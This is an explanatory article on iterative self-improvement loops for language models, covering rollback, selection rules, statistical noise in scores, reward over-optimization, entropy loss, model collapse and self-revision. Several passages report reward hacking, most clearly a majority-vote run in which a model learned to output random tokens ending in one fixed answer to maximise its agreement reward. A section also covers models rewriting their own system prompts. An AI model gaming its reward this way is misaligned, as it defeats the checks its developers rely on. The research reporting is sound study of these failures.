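# Rollback and selection in iterative self-improvement: how to keep performance from collapsing

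## What a self-improvement loop is and how its candidates are scored

A self-improvement loop is a procedure that repeatedly has an AI model propose changes to itself, or to the data, prompts and reward functions that shape it, and keeps some of those changes. Developers build such loops largely because expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that human feedback may carry little information once a model approaches human level in a domain. The paper defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation or correction and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. People may still supply a grader or a checker before the loop starts. *Recursive* self-improvement is a stronger condition, in which each gain makes the system better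 at producing the next. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that repeated optimization alone does not establish that a system meets this condition.

If version 4 is worse than version 3, and version 5 is built from version 4, the damage carries forward. Many loops improve for some rounds and then decline. The main defence is to save and score every version, and return to an earlier one when a new one is worse. In the 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and collaborators developed an early form of this idea, the success-story algorithm. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the algorithm stopped at intervals and undid any run of self-modifications that had not raised the long-term rate of reward.

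Schmidhuber later proposed a stricter version, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice for most changes and tested each change on a benchmark instead. Present-day loops generally do the same. Test scores can be misleading, so a loop that relies on them needs a way to undo changes, which a loop that accepted only proven improvements would not need.

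### The four steps of a round

One pass of the loop is called a round, and it has four steps: propose a change, build the changed version (which may mean training it), evaluate it on a set of tasks, and decide what to keep. Any version a round produces is called a candidate. The incumbent is the version currently kept, which a new candidate has to beat.

Loops differ mainly in what they change. Some update a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others leave the weights alone and update the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model, which Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Changing the scaffold takes less computation than changing the weights, and is typically faster and easier to reverse.

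*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a loop that updates the weights of a small language model, using grade-school math problems. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems, and a program discarded those whose final answers didn't match the known ones. In the first round, about 78 percent of the nearly 60,000 solutions remained. Fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small dataset) on the remaining solutions produced the next version of the model. Zhang measured that version's accuracy on separate problems and started the next round from it regardless of the result.

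Accuracy rose from 80.5 percent to 84.8, 86.2 and 86.6 over the first three rounds, then fell to 86.3 and 85.8 in the next two. Zhang found that repeated runs of the same evaluation differed by one or two points, which is more than this drop, so it looks more like a plateau than a decline. The decline is clearer in the ungraded version of the experiment, where the model trained on one randomly chosen solution per problem, right or wrong, and accuracy fell from 82.1 percent after the first round to 73.2 after the fifth.

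The other kind of loop keeps the model's weights frozen and rewrites a text that the model reads before each task. *BONSAI* (Shastri, Eswaran and colleagues, 2026) calls this text a skill and compares it to a short field manual covering which software library to use and which edge cases cause failures. *EvoGuard* (2026) stores the skill in a file called SKILL.md, which contains metadata and four sections: when to use the skill, the workflow, decision rules, and recovery and pitfalls. Because only the text changes, the method also suits proprietary models whose weights outsiders cannot access, an advantage that *DIVE* (2026) stresses.

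In each round of BONSAI on spreadsheet tasks, the frozen model attempts a small batch of tasks. A second model reads the attempts, along with the reason each wrong answer failed, and rewrites the skill, which is text given to the frozen model. Building a candidate therefore takes no training. The frozen model tries the batch again with the new text, and a script compares the finished workbooks cell by cell with the correct ones. The rewrite is kept only if it scores higher than the text it came from. Of 280 spreadsheet tasks not used in the search, the model solved 21 with no skill, 49 with a hand-written one, and 65 with the skill that a single run of the search found.

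### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

Loops that change weights take many of their terms from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The *reward* is the number a grader gives an answer, and a reward function is the procedure that computes it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a reward that had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and training shifted probability toward the answers whose reward was above the group's average.

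Over thousands of such steps a policy can move a long way from where it began. A *KL penalty* restrains it. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The penalty subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows as the policy departs from a reference policy, usually an earlier copy of the same model. DeepSeek estimated the divergence for each answer as

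ρ − ln ρ − 1,

where ρ is the probability that the reference policy gives the answer, divided by the probability that the current policy gives it. When the two agree, ρ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the reference policy considers the answer half as likely, the expression comes to 0.19, and if a tenth as likely, to 1.40. DeepSeek multiplied this by 0.001, so the restraint was light. It also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400. The penalty therefore discouraged large moves within each stretch and did nothing to hold the policy near its original starting point. Nor can a KL penalty bring back an earlier policy. For that someone has to have saved a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights at one point in training. For a skill file, an old copy of the text does the same job.

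Progress in such runs is usually measured by *pass@1*, the percentage of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several independent attempts to reduce the effect of luck. During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent without further training, so two scores are comparable only if they use attempts in the same way.

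### Measured score and true quality

Researchers normally divide their tasks into three sets. They derive changes from the *training set*, compare candidates on the *validation set*, and leave the *test set* untouched until the loop has finished. Shastri and colleagues split their spreadsheet benchmark into 80 training, 40 validation and 280 test tasks, and ran the test set once, at the end. A single task can be divided in a similar way. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model writes programs from a few visible examples, and a checker runs the chosen program on examples the model never saw, because a program can fit the visible ones without capturing the rule behind them.

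A separate test set is needed because selecting a candidate by its validation score is a way of fitting to the validation tasks. The top scorer on 40 validation tasks may win partly because it happens to suit those 40. Zhang's accuracies come from the benchmark's test problems, which is fine for drawing a curve. But anyone who used that curve to choose round three for release would have used the test set for validation, and would need fresh problems to measure how good that version is.

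The score used to train a candidate can also differ from the score used to select it. *SoftSkill* (2026) turns a skill into a block of trainable numbers and adjusts them by next-token prediction, which means guessing the next piece of text. It then scores the checkpoint from each pass through the training data by how well the model performs held-out validation tasks.

Behind all this lies the difference between *measured score*, which one finite evaluation reports, and *true quality*, the expected performance on the tasks that matter. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the true quality of a candidate c as

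f(c) = E[r(c, x)],

where x is a task drawn at random from the whole population of tasks and r is 1 if the candidate solves it and 0 if not. A loop never observes f. It observes the average of r over the n tasks in the validation set. For a candidate whose true quality is 60 percent, the standard error of that average, the typical size of its error, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / n. With 16 tasks this is about 12 percentage points, and with 256 tasks about 3. Many of the gains that loops report from one round to the next are smaller than 12 points.

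*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction for published benchmarks, between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov summarizes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as estimated performance across a broader population of similar questions. Rerunning the same 16 questions many times can give a very precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but it leaves generalized accuracy nearly as uncertain as before, because those 16 questions may not represent the rest.

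### Four rules for deciding what to keep

The simplest rule is to keep the latest version regardless of its score. Zhang's training loop followed this rule, and so does a model that rewrites skill files with no feedback on whether the rewrites help. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tested such rewriting with six models and found pass rates 14.6 points lower after thirty rewrites.

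Keeping the best means replacing the current version with a candidate only if the candidate scores higher. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) writes this rule as a formula, where S is the current skill, S′ is the candidate and J is the score on held-out data. The next skill is S′ if J(S′) > J(S), and S otherwise, so the current skill stays if the scores tie. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" applies the rule to a training program. According to Data Science Dojo, a coding agent edits the program, trains a small language model for five minutes and reads the validation score. If the score has improved, the edit becomes the new baseline. If not, a version-control command restores the old file. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

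A loop can also keep every earlier candidate in an archive with its score and pick the next starting point at random, favoring candidates with higher scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, works this way. A version is more likely to be picked if it has a higher score and less likely if many new versions have already been made from it, but every version has some chance of being picked.

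The remaining rule is to maintain a population by developing many candidates in parallel, copying and varying the better ones, and discarding the worse. According to Shastri and colleagues, the prompt optimizer GEPA keeps every candidate that is best on at least one validation task and mutates one of them. The distinction between a population and an archive is not sharp. Zhang and colleagues describe their archive as population-based, although it discards only agents that fail to run or can no longer edit code.

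The first two rules can lead to very different scores. In an invented example, the starting version scores 50 and the next four candidates score 58, 64, 61 and 47.

| Round | Candidate's score | Version held under "keep the latest" | Version held under "keep the best" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | 64 |

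If the developer keeps the latest candidate, they end up with a version three points worse than the one they started from. Keeping the best one instead gives them the candidate from round 2, though it takes some storage. The score of 64 is uncertain, though. If each score came from 100 tasks, its standard error would be about 5 points, so the gap between 64 and 61 would be almost no evidence of a real difference, but the drop to 47 would be hard to explain by chance.

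### The version to deploy and the version to continue from

The table doesn't show which candidate round 4 started from. The loop may have continued from the candidate that scored 61, with the developer going back to the saved copies at the end and shipping the one that scored 64. Or the developer may have rolled back after round 3 and continued from the 64. In that case, round 4 would have produced a different candidate instead of the 47, and we can't tell from the table what it would have scored.

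"The best" candidate can mean the version released to users or the version from which the search continues, and these need not be the same. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80-round run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 percent of tasks solved to 50 percent. Two of the final best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. A loop that built only on the top scorer would have abandoned that line. Zhang and colleagues read these drops as evidence for exploring widely, but many versions were tested on no more than 60 tasks, so some of the drops may be noise.

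Wang and colleagues tested the connection more directly, using the search trees of coding agents that rewrite themselves. They measured how well the scores guiding two earlier systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.44. The results of the descendants produced so far predicted better, so their own system uses those to choose which agent to modify next. It uses each agent's own test results to choose which one to return at the end.

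BONSAI makes the same separation. It steers the search by the average score of a skill and all its descendants, but ships the skill with the highest validation score. Shastri and colleagues considered penalizing skills whose descendants do badly when choosing which skill to ship. They decided against it because the penalty would favour the least explored skills, which have few or no descendants to reveal their weaknesses.

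A mistake is also more serious when choosing which version to deploy than when choosing a starting point. A poor starting point wastes some computation, and a later draw can correct it, but a poor deployed version reaches users. *StraTune* (2026) therefore makes the final choice in a separate stage. It saves every skill the loop accepted, including those that later updates replaced. After the search ends, it compares the current skill with each saved one in turn, and a saved skill replaces the current one only if it passes the comparison on two separate subsets of tasks.

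## Why a model retrained on its own output improves and then gets worse

Four mechanisms account for most of the declines researchers describe in loops that change a model's weights. The reward may only approximate what people want. The model may stop trying alternatives. Sampling errors may accumulate over generations. The model may also label its own training data and so confirm its own mistakes. Sampling errors make the model worse from the first round, but the other three mechanisms allow real improvement first, so early progress is a poor predictor of the final result.

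### Optimizing an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Because the reward model has flaws, a policy that trains against it for long enough will produce answers that score well but are not good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized policies against a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept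 rising.

They expressed the amount of optimization as the distance d from the starting policy, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. They then fitted a curve for each of two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: it writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With R as the gain in gold score, the curves are

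best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it back. Both depend on the reward model.

The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means α − 2βd = 0, so the best distance is α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it means α − β ln d − β = 0, so the best distance is exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times that distance. Past the peak, the gain falls back to zero at twice the best distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the best distance for reinforcement learning.

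If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented numbers), the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 answers, and choosing among more would make the result worse. A better reward model with half the β would move the peak to a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers, so small improvements in the reward model can greatly increase the number of answers to choose among before results get worse.

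Gao and his co-authors chose the form of the best-of-n curve using n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has a known defect very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. The two methods also shouldn't be compared by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning reaches the same improvement at a much larger KL divergence.

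Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in the gold score needs something other than independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model, such as systematic errors that optimization can exploit. Suppose the reward model's score were just the gold score plus such noise. Choosing high scores would then partly mean choosing lucky noise, and if the noise had the same variance as the gold score, half of the apparent gain would be real. The gold score would therefore keep rising, but more slowly than the reward model's score.

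*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these curves to methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward, so performance still rises and then falls without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In their model the gain in true reward can't exceed

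σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, moving further can buy improvement. Once K passes the logarithm, the data hold no more information about which answers are better. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add only about 2.3 to the useful KL budget. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 percent.

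Aouad and colleagues also found progress this slow in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences. For the smallest reward model, a curve in the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward, while a curve in the square root of M explained 80.3 percent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow progress. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training for future work.

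### A policy that runs out of alternatives

Many current loops replace the reward model with a checker, such as unit tests for code or known answers for maths. This removes most of the error that over-optimization exploits, but these runs stall too. The cause most often suspected is a loss of *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (the words and word fragments it writes). If the entropy is H, then e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is still choosing among. It is 2 when the model splits its probability equally between two tokens (H = ln 2) and 1 when one token is certain (H = 0).

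Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code, with nothing to hold entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped sharply and went on falling toward zero, while accuracy climbed and then levelled off. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R followed the curve

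R = −a e^H + b,

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. Going from two effective options to one and a half gains a/2, going from one and a half to one gains another a/2, and after that there is nothing left to spend. The ceiling is b − a. For one model family, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average.

The cause lies in the update itself. Training raises the probability of tokens that appear in better-than-average answers. If such a token was already likely, raising it takes probability away from its rivals and entropy falls. If it was rare, entropy rises. For a small update,

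change in H ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is a token's probability and Δz is the change that the update makes to its raw score. Models tend to be right when they are confident, so the covariance is mostly positive and entropy mostly falls. Once all of the model's answers to a problem are alike, they all earn the same reward, none is above average, and methods that compare answers within a group have nothing to learn from that problem.

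This formula predicts a plateau rather than a decline, because R only gets closer to b − a as entropy falls. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since other groups using different models or data saw different entropy patterns.

That caution now looks justified. Researchers still consistently report the drop in entropy, according to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), but the link between entropy and accuracy looks weaker. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the amount of entropy a method preserved did not predict its score. With the larger model, one method drove entropy close to zero early on and still solved 71.0 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, while the best method solved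 77.2 percent. The study ran each combination only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

Part of the explanation is that average entropy combines useful uncertainty with confusion. In every trained model they compared, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so some of the entropy that disappears is just confusion. But the variety of distinct correct strategies also shrank somewhat in every trained model where they could measure it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, also describes runs in which low entropy was productive, and recommends reading entropy together with validation scores. Low entropy may still do harm that accuracy scores don't show. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a greater loss of entropy was associated with a worse match between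 the model's confidence and its accuracy.

One of the runs in the six-method comparison failed in a way that could not be predicted from entropy curves. It used Clip-Cov, a method that Cui's group designed to slow the loss of entropy by leaving some tokens with positive covariance out of the update. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.8 percent of MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2 percent, or one problem, at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2 percent to 1.0 percent. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, so the problem gives the update no direction. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why the failure persisted. Accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run, so the practical way to recover would have been to restore a checkpoint from before the drop.

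### Training on unfiltered output

In some loops there is no reward, and each model trains on text written by the previous one. Researchers call the resulting degradation *model collapse*. To see how it starts, suppose a word should follow a certain phrase 1 percent of the time, and a new model learns from 100 examples of that phrase. There is a 37 percent chance that the word never follows the phrase in those examples. A model that learns by counting would then give the word a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it without outside data. Rare continuations disappear this way while common ones survive, which is called losing the tails of the distribution.

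Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out the whole course of this process for just such a counting model. Each generation trains on n samples. A share α of them is fresh real data, and the previous model writes the rest. If R₀ is the expected squared error of the first model, which learned from real data only, and n stays constant, then the error of generation t is

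R_t = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² R_{t−1}.

The first term is the new sampling error that each generation adds, and the second is the error it inherits. With no fresh data the inherited part passes on almost whole, so the second model has nearly twice the error of the first. There is no early rise here. In the long run the error settles at R₀ divided by 1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)², which for 1,000 samples per generation gives these values:

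| Share of fresh real data | Long-run error, as a multiple of the first model's |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

The thousandfold error in the top row is what a model would have if it picked one word at random, according to the true frequencies, and then wrote only that word. Even 1 percent of fresh data prevents this. But no row falls below 1, and with a fixed sample size no later model beats the first.

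Improvement requires larger samples as well as fresh data. If the share of real data stays above some minimum and the sample size n grows without limit, the error goes to zero. The share can even shrink over time if the samples grow fast enough. For example, it can shrink in proportion to 1/t if the sample size grows in proportion to t². Bakshi and Chakraborty also find that reusing data from earlier generations does not produce improvement over the rounds.

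Their formulas show that filtering out synthetic text with a detector can increase the long-run error. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 samples are real, and that a detector wrongly discards a tenth of the real ones and wrongly keeps a fifth of the synthetic ones. Filtering raises the real share from 10 percent to 33 percent but leaves only 270 samples. If those rates held in every generation, the long-run error would be about a quarter higher than with no filter, because the smaller sample would add more error than the cleaner mixture would remove. Synthetic text also becomes harder to detect as the model improves, because it looks more like real text.

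Filtering by correctness is different because the checker adds information the model lacks. That is why Zhang's grade-school maths model declined when it trained on its ungraded solutions but improved at first when it trained only on the correct ones. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's terms, the known answers work somewhat like fresh real data because they bring in outside information every round. But they don't fully protect the tails, because a problem the model never solves contributes no training examples, so the filtered data lean toward what the model already does well.

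### Labels from the model's own majority

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model without an answer key. They had the model write 32 answers to each problem, took the most common final answer as the label, and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it.

Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, and the other 18 scatter over many different answers. The vote makes 12 the label, and training pushes the model toward giving that answer every time. If 12 is right, the model gets a correct label for a problem it solved in only 44 percent of its attempts. If 12 is wrong, training pushes it just as hard toward never solving the problem. For a reasonably competent model, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is, so early in training the helpful updates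 outnumber the harmful ones.

Average accuracy on three held-out competition sets roughly doubled at its peak, and with two of the three training sets the method matched training on true answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 contest problems called DAPO, performance peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then deteriorated, while a run trained on the true answers kept improving. Performance also declined with a second training set after more than two passes through the data.

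As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement and the KL divergence from the original model both suddenly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found strings of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward because attempts that all give the same answer all agree with the majority. Learning it can also be easier than learning more maths.

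A keep-best rule that used the agreement reward as its score would have picked the collapsed model, because that model had the highest reward of the run. Average token entropy is not a reliable warning of collapse either, since random strings have high entropy even when the final answers have none. These runs used a default KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but the model still drifted away from the reference model. Shafayat's group recommends keeping a small validation set with true answers and stopping training when accuracy on that set peaks.

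### A run that rose from 25 to 81 percent and fell to near zero

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports the sharpest rise and fall covered here. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The model's pass@1 rose from 25 percent to 81 percent by about step 50, then fell to near zero by step 200. The training data and the objective stayed the same throughout.

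None of the four mechanisms fits this curve well. Unfiltered training would have made the model worse from the start. Majority labels weren't used, since tests graded the programs. A loss of entropy would produce a plateau rather than a collapse. Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimization, meaning that the policy narrows around brittle habits until it loses its general ability to write code. That is possible, but it isn't over-optimization in Gao's sense, in which the score that the policy trains on keeps rising while true quality falls. In Lin's run, the trained score itself collapsed. The closest match is the Clip-Cov run, where the model stopped producing anything the checker would accept and so had nothing left to learn from. The same could happen in Lin's setup, because when no program passes, none earns a reward.

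The measurement shows little about how far performance really fell. At each step, pass@1 was the share of 16 programs that passed the tests for one randomly drawn problem. The headline figures of 25 and 81 percent match 4 and 13 passes out of 16, so each may describe a single problem, and an easy problem followed by a hard one would look like a collapse. Lin averages over five steps to show trends, but each average still covers only five problems. If a model always solved half of all problems and never solved the other half, such an average would have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

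Some of this noise may be visible in the run itself. When Lin restarted training from a copy saved at step 150, which the paper labels as collapsed, the first reading was 41 percent, higher than the 31 percent from the step-100 copy, which it labels as only degrading. The 200-step run also used a single random seed, and in Lin's 20-step runs the average drop from peak to end was only about 17 points. Part of that drop would appear even without a real decline, because the peak of a noisy series tends to be higher than its last point. I put more weight on the Clip-Cov failure as evidence that sudden collapses happen, because that fall showed up across 500 problems.

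The same doubt hangs over Lin's finding that KL penalties did not help. Lin compared training without a penalty, with a fixed penalty weight of 0.05, and with a weight that rose from 0.01 to 0.03. Each version trained for three stretches of 50 steps, and each stretch began from the weights where the last had ended. These are the pass@1 readings at the end of each stretch:

| Training | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch |
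| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Fixed penalty | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Rising penalty | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Every stretch also had a peak of at least 94 percent, but that doesn't prove the model learned something and then lost it. If the model could solve just a tenth of the problems on all 16 attempts, a stretch of 50 random problems would almost certainly include one of them. The low endings are slightly stronger evidence of a decline, because all six readings with a penalty are at or below 10 percent. But even without any decline, a model that always solved a quarter of the problems and never solved the rest would produce six low endings in a row about 18 percent of the time.

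So the table gives no evidence that a KL penalty prevents collapse, and it is too noisy to establish Lin's claim that a penalty makes things worse. Gao's experiments also found no protective effect beyond that of stopping the run earlier, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao et al. warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lin attributes the harm to the penalty tying each stretch to the damaged model from the end of the previous one. That can't explain the first stretch, where the reference would have been the undamaged original and the penalized runs still ended at 7 and 0 percent.

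## Why repeated revision of prompts, code and training plans gets worse

Performance can also decline when an AI agent repeatedly revises a prompt, a program, a reward function or a plan for training another model, even though these loops never build on damaged weights. Later versions are often no better than earlier ones. Some of the damage can carry over in the text, since a bad line in a prompt stays until someone removes it. But revision can fail even when every attempt starts from scratch.

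### Training plans that restart from the same model

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to improve a language model by designing its training data. Each agent ran on a different model: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. In each attempt, the agent wrote a dataset and chose a few training settings. A shared service then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on that data and returned a score and records of what the trained model had done. The agent used these to plan its next attempt, within a budget of 16 hours and $500. Each agent did one run on each of six benchmarks, which covered software engineering, command-line work, science questions and competition maths, for a total of 24 runs.

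A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs the agent continued after reaching its highest score; 18 of them ended lower and 5 returned to that score. Every attempt started from the same base model, so damage carried over from earlier attempts can't explain the lower scores. Either the revised plans were worse, or the peaks were partly luck.

Luck probably explains much of it. The peak is by definition the highest score in a run, so no later attempt could have beaten it. The median run had only 4.5 attempts, and if their order had been random, the last attempt would have held the top score in roughly a quarter of the runs. It held or shared the top score in 6 of 24, counting the one run that stopped at its peak. So 18 out of 23 is weak evidence that plans got worse over time. It is better evidence that feedback did not steadily improve them, because if it had, the last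 attempt would usually have been the best.

Meng and colleagues also scored each chosen model again on the same tasks, which gives some idea of the noise in the scores. One model went from 64 to 52 percent on the science questions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, two of the four chosen models gained about 4.5 points and two lost about 2. Some declines are no larger than these changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's last attempt on Terminal-Bench solved 12 tasks, while its best solved 14. But some plans really were much worse than others. On one software benchmark, a model trained on only the final action of each example scored 39 percent, while one trained on every turn scored 8.

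A smaller trial shows how a plan can do harm. An agent running on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tried to improve the same model, which solved 33 percent of a set of software tasks before any training. The agent's first scored attempt got 8 percent, because its conversion program had left the tools' outputs out of the training examples. Repairs raised the score to 21 percent, but then training on a dataset of ten examples lowered it to 16 percent. To test whether training itself was lowering the score, the agent trained for a single step on one tiny example. This almost unchanged model scored 22 percent, the best of the run, and the agent selected it.

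Keeping the best attempt still left the agent with a lower score than it started with. In 4 of the 24 main runs, the chosen model also scored below the untrained one. Keeping the best attempt only protects against this if the starting version is one of the candidates.

Stopping at the first disappointing score is also unreliable. On the 2026 AIME, Sonnet 5 scored no higher than 15 percent in its first eight attempts, then 55 percent in its ninth.

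### Revisers that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones

In the simplest revision loop, a model answers a question, looks for mistakes in its answer and then answers again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, ran it for several rounds with GPT-3.5 on two sets of school maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. When they used the answer key to count only changes from wrong to right, accuracy rose steadily, but this measure could not fall because it ignored changes from right to wrong. When they counted all changes, accuracy was unstable and fell by as much as 3 points. The model often changed at least as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With tools such as a code runner, it made fewer correct answers wrong, but accuracy could still fall.

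The balance between repairs and breakages is easy to write down. If a is the current accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ab.

Suppose a reviser fixes 15 percent of wrong answers (r) and breaks 5 percent of right ones (b). A model at 60 percent accuracy gains 3 points in the first round, but a model at 90 percent loses 3 points because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. If the two rates stay constant, both models approach r/(r + b), or 75 percent. The same reviser can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, so the risk from another revision grows as a loop's accuracy rises.

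Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, fit this pattern. Across five models, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. It lowered accuracy by 2.6 percent on easy questions and 1.1 percent on hard ones, where fewer answers were correct to begin with. In about 70 percent of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had mistaken something correct for an error.

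Newer models are better at correcting their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on a single round of correction and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The gains were most consistent on logic puzzles where finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76 to 94 percent on these puzzles without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, for a small net loss. The older finding that self-correction fails is therefore too broad, but the gains still depend on whether the model can check its own work. The study also tested only one round, so it provides little evidence about the effect of ten.

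Training can help models revise their own answers. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, found no clear sign that ordinary models could improve their answers over repeated rounds, and some got worse. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of weaker and stronger answers, a separate reward model scored its responses higher from one round to the next.

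### Pressure to change something when nothing is broken

A model that is asked for an improvement every round tends to make a change every round. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. When the instructions set no goal, models chose to stop in 15 of 18 runs. When the instructions asked for a better version, they chose to stop in only 7 of 18.

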